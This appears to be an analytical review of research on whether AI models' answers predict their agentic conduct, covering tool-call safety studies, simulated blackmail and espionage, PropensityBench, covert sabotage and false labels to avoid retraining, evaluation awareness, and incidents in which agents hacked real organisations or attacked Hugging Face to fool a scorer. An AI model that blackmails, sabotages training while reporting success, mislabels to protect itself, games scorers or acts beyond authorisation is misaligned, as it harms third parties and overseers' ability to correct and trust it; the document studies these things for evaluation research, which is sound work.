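| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Much of this comes from models using tools less, or not at all. The safety prompt raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 called no tool from 22% to 67%. DeepSeek's odd improvement under the prompt urging tool use has the same explanation, since it made no call in 35% of those runs, up from 7%. Among runs with at least one tool call under the neutral prompt, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

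Cartagena and Teixeira conclude from this that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools and that the models reason roughly equally badly about safety once they use them. That doesn't follow, because leaving out the runs without calls removes most of the good conduct. When someone asks for data they have no right to see, the proper response is often to make no tool call. Comparing how often each model used its tools on the legitimate requests would show whether Claude avoids tools in general or only when it should.

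#### What the 79% is a percentage of

In the study, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs under the prompt urging tool use, and in 211 of them (79.3%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. Those 211 runs are 28% of all runs in that condition, and about a third of the runs in which GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call. The 79% figure is useful for deciding whether to trust a refusal, and the 28% figure for estimating how often the model both refuses and attempts a forbidden call in the same run.

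The 79% also depends on how often the model refuses without making a forbidden call. If GPT-5.2 had refused another 200 requests without calling any tool, the rate would have fallen to 45% (211 of 466), even with the same 211 contradictory runs. Claude's rate in the same condition was 7.2%, partly because it refused far more often without a forbidden call. A model that never refuses has no GAP cases, so Cartagena and Teixeira warn against reading a rate of zero as evidence of safety.

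A more serious problem is that a third of the runs had enforcement on, meaning that software blocked forbidden calls and told the model so. In those runs, a final message such as "I cannot access these records" may accurately report what happened, yet the program could count it as a refusal. The published rates for each model and prompt imply roughly 1,000 GAP cases in total, while a separate breakdown of failures that excludes the runs with enforcement contains 511. So about half of the cases seem to come from the third of runs with enforcement.

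The remaining 511 cases make up about 6% of some 9,000 runs, and only a tenth of the 4,972 runs without enforcement in which a model attempted a forbidden call. Contradictions between text and action appeared in all six models, but in the other nine-tenths of those 4,972 runs the final message did not count as a refusal, and the model often passed on the private data.

The study's subtitle is *Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety in LLM Agents*, but it does not test transfer directly, because it does not also give the same models the same requests in a chat without tools. Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparison of chat and agent behaviour is better evidence for the subtitle's claim.

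Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesise that models produce text and tool calls through partly separate internal pathways, and that safety training has mostly shaped the text. Some transcripts fit this hypothesis. GPT-5.2, for example, sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its text while putting the real social security number into a tool call. Another transcript suggests a different cause. In its reasoning, Claude identified an attempted jailbreak and said it would not help bypass security. It then tried to read four production passwords anyway, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether the user had permission. Its action was consistent with its reasoning, which mistakenly relied on those controls to stop the call.

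### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

A model that recognizes a danger when asked about it may still fail to avoid it when acting. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in three steps in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*. They first asked models whether actions were dangerous, such as running the command that deletes everything on a Linux machine, and the models were right over 98% of the time. When the models had to spot the same kinds of risk in a record of an agent's actions, their performance fell by more than 23%. When the models acted as agents, they avoided the risky action in fewer than 26% of cases. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern.

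The models in this study are now old, and they were asked for a judgement, not a prediction. Tang and colleagues added a component that rewrote the specific record as an abstract description, and another that judged the proposed action from that description. Together, these cut risky actions by 55.3% compared with ordinary agents. So the agents took risky actions at least partly because the danger was harder to recognise among the details of a real task than in a short hypothetical question.

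A gap between reports and actions can also appear when the model has nothing to gain from misbehaving and no reason to flatter anyone. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. For three moves in which it tried to walk into a wall, they asked it separately whether that direction was blocked, and it correctly said yes each time. These three failures were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the gap occurs. The researchers caution that a separate question may bring out information that the model did not use when it chose its move.

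In the grid experiment, before any written reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave the move it would eventually make an average probability of only 0.34, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four moves. By the last quarter of its reasoning, the probability had risen to 0.92. Jaipersaud and Creager's one-letter method, which reads off a letter at the start, may therefore be a poor guide to what a model does when it reasons before acting, though this result from mazes may not apply to moral dilemmas.

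Okcu and colleagues also added a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual action, and switched in 62.5% of cases when it had been at least 95% sure. This fits the other interpretation of the inserted letters, that models readily act on whatever conclusion they find written down.

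Even on harmless tasks, models can fail to call a tool they need or call one they don't. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models arithmetic problems and a calculator. They counted a model as needing the calculator if it failed at least once in ten attempts without it. Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator but didn't call it on 39% of all problems, while Qwen3-8B called it without needing it on 38%. A model's general readiness to call tools, which has nothing to do with right and wrong, will therefore affect any count of harmful tool calls. Evaluators can estimate this readiness by including harmless tasks with the same tools, as Cartagena and Teixeira did with their controls.

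### Format, missing information and inability

A gap comes from format if it remains when both versions contain the same facts and make it equally easy to refuse. The jump from 47.8% in free text to 73.8% with a tool call is the best candidate, because the story stayed the same. But the prompts did not make refusal equally easy, so the true effect of format could be smaller. A fairer comparison would give the tool version a plainly named tool for declining, repeat the invitation to refuse and drop the hints about scoring. The low rate in the one-letter version may also be due more to the blunt naming of the harm than to the one-letter format.

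Missing information explains much of the fall from 25.4% to 2.8% when the mailbox was closed, since the messages were identical. A hypothetical question gives the model all the facts, so its answer describes what it would do once it has them. The access test also measures how often the model finds them. An evaluator can estimate how often the model finds the facts and how often it acts on them, then multiply the two rates. If the sales-report agent finds the password on one night in twenty and would use it on 30% of those nights, it will log in on 1.5% of all nights. The model's answer of 30% could be accurate even though a test of ordinary nights gave the lower rate.

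Inability is harder to isolate. With all the messages open and no note, the model had the facts and still reached neither outcome in 41.5% of runs. In some of those runs it may have failed to connect the facts, like the agent that reported the wall and walked into it. In others it may have sensibly chosen to escalate. Splitting the "neither" label would separate these cases. For the closed mailbox, it would also help to record whether the model opened the messages that mattered. If it behaves the same after reading all of them as it does when the messages are already open, missing information explains the whole difference between the two setups.

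The distinction matters most when a developer replaces one model with a better one. Suppose a more capable model resolved the conflict in a closed mailbox in 86.9% of runs, as often as Qwen did with a single tool call. If the harmful share of those resolved runs stayed at 17.6%, the harmful rate across all runs would rise from 2.8% to 15%. If the share were 43.4%, as it was for Qwen with the messages open, the rate would rise to 38%. Either increase could happen without the new model being any more willing to do harm than the old one.

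## What models do when the tools and stakes are simulated

Jaipersaud and Creager modelled their mailbox on a study that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2025. Anthropic's researchers had sixteen models handle a company's email, and twelve of them, in more than half of their runs, blackmailed an executive to stop him from replacing them. Nobody had told the models to do this, and the researchers had invented the company, the executive and the emails.

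### How a simulation is built

The model encounters a simulation as text. A system prompt gives it a role, and messages from fictional colleagues introduce routine work and a dilemma.

When a model calls a simulated tool, a script or another language model can produce the result. PropensityBench, the set of tests with one safe and one forbidden tool, uses a script. Each tool checks its inputs against a stored list of facts and returns further facts from the same list. The agent has to collect several of these before it can call the safe tool, so Sehwag and colleagues run a search algorithm on every scenario to confirm that the agent can obtain them. Scripted tools behave the same way in every run, but they can't respond to anything their designer did not foresee. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, another language model (the auditor) plays the agent's colleagues and makes up what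 the tools return. The agent can then try almost anything, but the auditor may contradict itself or nudge the story towards a dramatic ending.

Researchers also have to label each run. A program can do this if the misconduct is a call to one particular function. Otherwise a judge model reads the transcript. Anthropic's 2025 study used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, together with a search for certain strings.

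Unlike a question, a simulation requires the model to produce the act itself, such as a threatening email with an address and a deadline. The model makes a choice, although no email reaches anyone. How well that choice predicts what the model would do with real access depends partly on whether the model took the situation to be real.

### The blackmail study

In the first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a real computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, and read the mailbox of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. It learned that Kyle Johnson, an executive, was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. It then sent him a message hinting that it knew about the affair.

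Having the model operate a screen was too slow for hundreds of runs, so the main experiments put the emails in the prompt as text and asked the model to deliberate before acting. Few runs could therefore end harmlessly just because the model never opened the right message, which is a common cause of low rates of harmful behavior when a model has to search a mailbox. This setup also made the test more like asking the model a detailed question.

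The researchers varied two motives. The emails either announced that a new model would replace the current one or ruled this out. The model either had a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction, or had no such goal. A second scenario tested espionage instead of blackmail, with a supposed rival company asking for confidential defence blueprints. The table gives the results for six of the sixteen models, with 100 runs in each condition.

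| Model | Blackmail, both motives | Blackmail, replacement only | Espionage, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When neither motive was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run of one model leaked anything. This is good evidence that the conflicts caused the behaviour. The table also shows that a model's behaviour in one scenario is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed anyone merely to avoid replacement, but it leaked the blueprints almost every time.

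Explicit rules reduced the harmful behavior but did not eliminate it. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, and an instruction not to disclose confidential information cut its espionage rate from 96% to 75%. In a deliberately far-fetched scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die in a server room. Most of the ten models tested canceled the alert in at least some runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94%.

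These percentages do not estimate how often an email agent would blackmail its employer. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more, and they closed off the ethical alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic also acknowledges that putting the affair next to the shutdown may have made blackmail look like the expected response. The study does refute any claim that these models would never blackmail an employer.

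It did not compare the models' actions with their own predictions, but Blandfort and Pawar later did so with newer models on similar scenarios.

### A forbidden tool under pressure

In PropensityBench, the safe tool always fails, so the model has no acceptable way to finish its task and should give up. Sehwag and colleagues built 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biological weapons, chemical weapons and self-proliferation (a model copying itself or gathering resources), and ran each with six kinds of pressure. For the kind they label "evaluation awareness", they tell the agent that fewer and fewer people are checking its actions. Despite the label, this has nothing to do with the agent noticing a test.

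A run starts with the task alone, followed by up to twelve messages that apply increasing pressure. The senders also rise in rank, from an automated notice up to the board. The agent gets up to twelve turns after each message and can see everything that has happened so far. The run counts as a failure if the agent calls the forbidden tool even once.

On average, the twelve models, all from 2024 or 2025, failed in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest final rate, 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 79.0%. These scores correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with general ability, as measured by a popular ranking of chat models.

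Not all of that rise has to come from pressure, because a longer run also gives the agent more chances to fail. If a model had the same probability p of failing in each of the thirteen rounds, independently of the others, it would fail at some point with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹³

For o3, p was 2.2% in the round without pressure, which gives 25% over thirteen rounds. Its measured rate was lower than that, so its rise is no evidence that pressure made it worse. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, 3.7% in the first round gives 39%, but the measured rate was 77.8%, far more than extra chances would explain. Treating the rounds as independent is crude, since p probably varies a lot between scenarios. A control run with twelve neutral reminders would properly separate the effect of pressure from the effect of extra chances.

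The names of the forbidden tools also made a large difference. One tool was called "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" in one version and "enable_direct_log_access_mode" in the other. With harmless-sounding names like the second, o4-mini's failure rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the warnings about the consequences stayed the same. This matches the earlier finding that Qwen rejected a harm when it was described bluntly and then carried it out when it was described in routine language.

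Sehwag and colleagues also asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool. In more than 99% of scenarios the models said no, so their failures did not come from ignorance of the rules. This question did not test whether the models could predict their own behavior, because it was about the rules and not about what they would do. To test that, the researchers would have had to ask whether the model would use the tool after the twelfth message.

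### Perfect scores and new failures

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in the 2025 evaluation. These models may behave better in general. They may also recognise the test, or have learned how to behave in scenarios that look like it.

Recent models still misbehave in newly written scenarios. In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four kinds of failure in models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They found the failures by writing scenarios, running them in Petri and reading the transcripts. For three of the failures, they ran each model 20 times, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. For the fourth, false labels, they made 90 calls per model in each condition.

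| Failure | Setting and access | Rates |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | A fictional AI lab, where the model can edit code, run training jobs and message the team | Gemini 3.1 Pro 11 of 20, Kimi K2.6 1 of 20, ten other models 0 of 20 |
| Tampering with records for a fraudster | A company founder's laptop, with files, email and Slack | From 20 of 20 (DeepSeek V4) to 0 of 20 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
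| False labels | A training pipeline, where the model reads a transcript and returns one label | Claude models 62–86%, other models 1–14% |
| Leaking safety results | A fictional team at Anthropic, with Slack and shared files but no working external email | Claude Opus 4.7 3 of 20, six models 1 of 20, six models 0 of 20 |

Lynch and colleagues don't report asking the models beforehand what they would do, so the four cases can't show whether asking would have revealed the problem.

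In the sabotage scenario, the team wants to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and Gemini has already objected. It finds that the training job will load a file from a local folder without checking it. In one run, Gemini put a file full of zeros there so that the job would finish normally but change nothing, then reported success. It admitted this only afterward, when the project lead asked whether the job had departed from the approved plan. In other runs, Gemini made up the expected measurements and edited records to hide what it had done. Open interference was far more common than secret interference. Each model tested blocked or altered the job without permission but told the team in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

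GPT-5.5's conduct varied widely between runs of the fraud scenario, in which a founder who is winding up his company has paid himself $35,000 and wants to get rid of the evidence. The model altered the records in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it refused to send investors a misleading notice. In yet another, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence, and warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. "I would help" and "I would refuse" would both be poor predictions here, so a useful prediction would have to give a rate for each kind of conduct.

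The false-label test involves no tools and is a forced choice with a stated consequence. A model reads a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an order on ethical grounds, and must label the transcript compliant or non-compliant with the order. When told that transcripts labeled non-compliant would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview labeled the refusal compliant in 85.6% of calls. When the consequence was attached to the compliant label instead, it did so in 16.7% of calls. Only the stated consequence had changed, so it must have caused the difference. Some Claude models gave the false label in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls even when they could decline to answer.

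This matters for simulations in general because they depend on model judges. Lynch and colleagues had Petri's auditor label the runs it had just conducted, under the same threat of retraining. As the auditor, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its runs, while GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. GPT-5.5, the judge for the other three failures, gave a false label in 11.1% of calls in the transcript test, so its verdicts need some checking too.

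The leaking scenario shows a different problem with grading, which is that a model can coach a person to leak instead of leaking itself. Claude Opus 4.5, playing an assistant called Atlas, comes to believe that the company has published a false safety claim. With its own external email blocked, it gives a frightened junior colleague the evidence and helps her word a post for a channel shared with researchers at other companies. The auditor had instructions never to suggest going outside the company, so the idea came from the model. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to recognise such coaching, so they counted only leaks that a model made itself, and Opus 4.5 scored 0 of 20.

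A score of zero in 20 runs is weak reassurance. When there are no hits, the upper end of the researchers' 95% interval is z²/(n + z²), where z = 1.96 and n is the number of runs. For 20 runs that is 16%, or about one run in six. The comparison between models is also uneven, because the researchers refined the sabotage scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok might have looked worse in a scenario refined against it.

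### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is the biggest threat to the validity of simulations, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass every test it recognizes. Anthropic looked for this in 2025 by adding a notice to the blackmail prompt, telling Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first work out which. The model said the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs and an evaluation in 64.8%. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it said were real and 6.5% of those it said were evaluations.

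The difference is large, but it is a correlation. The researchers did not assign the model's belief; they grouped runs by whether the model called the scenario real or a test. In one run, the model might dwell on how conveniently the emails fit together, which could make it more likely both to call the scenario a test and to hesitate over blackmail. In another, the model might already be leaning towards blackmail and call the situation real because that makes the threat urgent. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action.

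The two groups account for about 80 cases of blackmail. Even if the model also blackmailed in all 69 runs where it gave no verdict, the overall rate with the notice would be 30%, compared with 86% or 96% without it. This comparison is better because the researchers did control whether the notice was there. The notice probably caused most of the drop, perhaps by making the model suspect a test, or just by making it more careful.

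Models vary widely in how often they notice a test without being prompted. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5, and every other model in no more than 2. These counts are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suspicious model and also sabotaged the most. It did so covertly in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned an evaluation and 4 of the 8 where it did not. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that its suspicion and its sabotage both came from recognising the scenario as a test. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

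Intervening on the network gives stronger evidence than reading its reasoning. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in an evaluation, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%, so part of its restraint depended on recognising the test. The model still refrained in about 93% of runs, which implies that most of its restraint had other sources, if the suppression was thorough. Suppressing these representations may also disturb other processing in the network, and a comparison with suppressing unrelated representations would help to check this.

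Evaluators can also make their simulations harder to recognise. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure of how easily Petri transcripts can be distinguished from real deployments, and used it to test the effect of giving the auditor real deployment resources. Models can also mistake real access for simulated access. In one set of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

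These problems don't justify going back to asking models what they would do. A hypothetical question is at least as easy to recognise as a simulation, since its wording usually makes clear that the situation isn't real. If suspicion makes a model behave better, it can also make the model describe better behaviour when asked. An evaluator can make a simulated mailbox more realistic, but can hardly disguise a question that asks "what would you do".

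Questions have one advantage over simulations. When a model recognises a simulation and behaves well, the evaluator learns only how it behaves in simulations. But even if a model knows it is only being asked a question, it could still correctly predict what it would do if it believed the situation was real, and the evaluator could ask for exactly that prediction. The model would have to know this about itself and be willing to report it, and the near-zero forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar collected give little reason to expect either.

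### Training on the scenarios

A model can also pass because its developer trained it on near-copies of the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account behind Anthropic's announcement, describes how this happened and how useful that training was.

They attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4, nearly all of which consisted of chats without tools. Repeating that training on a smaller scale barely reduced misbehaviour in the agentic tests, which supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's suspicion that chat training mostly improves behaviour in chats.

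Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehaviour by training a model on scenarios like those in the tests. They generated tens of thousands of honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt the model to do something unethical to achieve its goal. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model had resisted. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on honeypots did not improve the model's results in a broader automated audit that used other situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore call the method risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

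Of Anthropic's released models, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had any of this training. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, yet in situations unlike the honeypots it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. The good scores of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are therefore weak evidence of good character. The later models' scores are stronger evidence, but not conclusive, because any model whose first round of training took place after June 2025 may have been trained on text about Kyle Johnson and his affair.

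Kutasov and colleagues had more success fine-tuning the model on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This matched the best results from honeypots with a small fraction of the text, and it also improved the results of the broader audit. Training the model only to give advice changed how it acted, so what a model says in a chat and what it does with tools are connected, even though neither has reliably predicted the other.

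Small details of a scenario still affect how a model behaves. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better when the prompt called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that under another name the model acts less like the character its safety training gave it and more like the AIs of science fiction. Evaluators can change the names, the company and the temptation to find out whether a model that behaves well in one version of a scenario also does so in others.

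That requires scenarios that are new to the model. Lynch and colleagues want the field to agree on fixed, shared versions of their settings, so that no developer's models are tested on scenarios refined specifically against them. Shared scenarios would make comparisons between developers fairer, but they would also be the easiest to train on.

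## What models have done with real access

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. All four happened during the misconfigured cybersecurity tests mentioned earlier, in which the models had internet access but were told they didn't. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret text. The instructions didn't mark any system as off limits, and the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

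Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search missed a batch of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then ran a filter over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million the filter flagged. The review found no other case as serious.

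These totals are not enough to calculate a rate of misconduct. The first three incidents spanned six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the first search, but Anthropic does not report in how many of the others the model had both a working connection and a reason to misuse it.

| Model | What it did | What it took the target to be |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
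| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its practice target shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered a real company's application, then downloaded and altered user records | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

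### What the models believed

Anthropic first said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that the models' written reasoning didn't support such a strong claim.

Researchers showed each tool result from a Mythos 5 run, without the rest of the transcript, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps. It could recognise the evidence, but after hours of work on the task it read nearly all of it as part of the simulation or ignored whether the system was real.

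The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that it might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. Telling the model that no operator would read its answer raised the rate of acknowledgement from 13% to 27%. If an evaluator had asked only once, the answer would therefore have depended as much on the timing and wording of the question as on what the model believed.

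The model's stated belief about whether the target was real also had little effect on what it did. At one decision point, the researchers edited the transcript to make the target look more real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original plan only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

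Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When questioned during its attack, it said that the target was a real company 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real did not change its conduct, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%.

Anthropic concludes that the incidents reveal two tendencies in its models, to interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue (biased reasoning) and to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm (recklessness). It had seen milder forms of both before. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they did, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to hack anything. Seven runs of exercises from a single supplier are weak evidence for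 that last judgement, and Anthropic is assessing its own products. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

### What a question beforehand could have shown

Researchers inserted questions into the internal research model's transcript, asking whether it would carry on if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. This is the closest available comparison, since Anthropic does not report asking the models in advance what they would do if an exercise turned out to be connected to the real internet.

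Another experiment suggests that the model's answer was largely correct, even though its actions seemed to contradict it. When the researchers inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the company was real, it backed off in every rerun, compared with only 5.5% of reruns without the statement. The model had correctly predicted what it would do if it knew the target was real, but it was much worse at working out that the target was real.

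The agent that repairs the sales report could fail in the same way. It might truthfully say that it would never use a colleague's password, then find one and decide that it must belong to an old test account. To catch this, an evaluator would have to describe the file without saying whose password it is, and ask how the agent would interpret it. Even that might not be enough, because a short question doesn't recreate the effect of a long task. The fresh copies of Mythos 5, which had not spent hours on an attack, read the evidence differently. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns if it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since reading it.

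Simulations had not revealed the problem either. Anthropic's audits before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of its runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The right scenario could therefore probably have exposed the problem before release. But such a scenario is much easier to think of afterwards, and the AI auditor running these simulations was actively trying to provoke misconduct. In every harmful run, the model also treated at least part of the situation as fake, this time correctly.

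### Open internet access by design

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models real internet access and had the developers' filters switched off because it wanted to measure the most they could do in a cyberattack. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what they found in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

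In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but notes that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs combined. The runs influenced one another, so these percentages are only rough. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort, so the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent decisions.

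AISI had not expected conduct this severe. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because the instruction had not seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. AISI reports no earlier attempt to ask the models about such a situation or to simulate it, so it is unknown whether either method would have predicted the result. AISI describes the evidence so far about what the agents believed as mixed.

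Agents may have misbehaved because the task was hard, because they had open internet access, and because a faulty prompt in some runs led them to think that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs without it. AISI cannot tell how much each factor contributed because it had no matching set of runs with a solvable task and a clear rule about outsiders.

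### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program using one specified weakness. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but one with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for the rest.

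Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, use about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board to reconstruct what followed. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it into passing them. They believed it would read their transcripts and look for cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out.

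Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

The agents showed scruples about some actions, but it was hard to predict which. One agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and put the idea to the board. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering, and the first complied. The agent that vetoed the email had also found the stolen Hugging Face credentials. If an evaluator had asked it beforehand whether it would deceive people, a reassuring answer might have been accurate but would have revealed nothing about the hacking.

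Wijk and colleagues do not compare the agents' behavior with what the agents would have predicted, and doing so would now be difficult for the main model. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated, and the investigators could not question it. Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed the attack anyway. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part until one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose steeply, and eventually more than 90% of the agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined in.

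The agents' earlier behaviour was the best available guide to what they would do later. According to OpenAI, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and on 26 June one gained administrator access to the system that hosted the boards. OpenAI paused some evaluations in early July, fixed the weakness that had allowed this and wiped the board. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and the agents had a new board running the next day.

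The figure of 700 out of 1,200 describes agents that had found the board. The investigators received transcripts selected for traces of the board or the intrusion, so the figure does not show what share of all OpenAI's agents would attack a company. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had supplied about 5% of the agents under investigation. They worry that its summaries were too charitable.

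Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack that included a message board. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that a habit of cheating makes such an attack more likely. Anthropic did not test OpenAI's models, so the results don't show whether a simulation would have caught the problem in them.

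### Cheating that models disown

The agents on the message board were trying to pass a test without solving it, as models had already been doing on a smaller scale. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited faults in scoring code to get impossibly high scores on software and research tasks. When asked, the models showed that they knew the user didn't want this, and they disavowed cheating. METR had tested the tasks on people and agents to make sure the instructions were clear, and it concludes that the models understood what users wanted and cheated anyway.

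Those models are now old, but Anthropic got a similar result when it questioned Opus 4.7 in 2026. When the model claimed its attack was authorised, the researchers asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system. The model conceded every time that it had no permission. Anthropic also mentions that Claude Fable 5 described price fixing as unethical, then argued itself into doing it in a simulated business.

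Like the models that Sehwag and colleagues asked about forbidden tools, these models judged an act rather than predicting what they would do themselves. Their answers help rule out misunderstanding as the cause, but they are not failed predictions.

### Replaying the record

An incident involves whichever model was running and usually comes to light because something went visibly wrong, by which time the harm is done. Odd network traffic set off AISI's alarm, and an agent that produced less unusual traffic might have gone unnoticed. Nobody can rerun an incident, but researchers can replay a recorded transcript with one factor changed, which gives them some of the evidence an experiment would.

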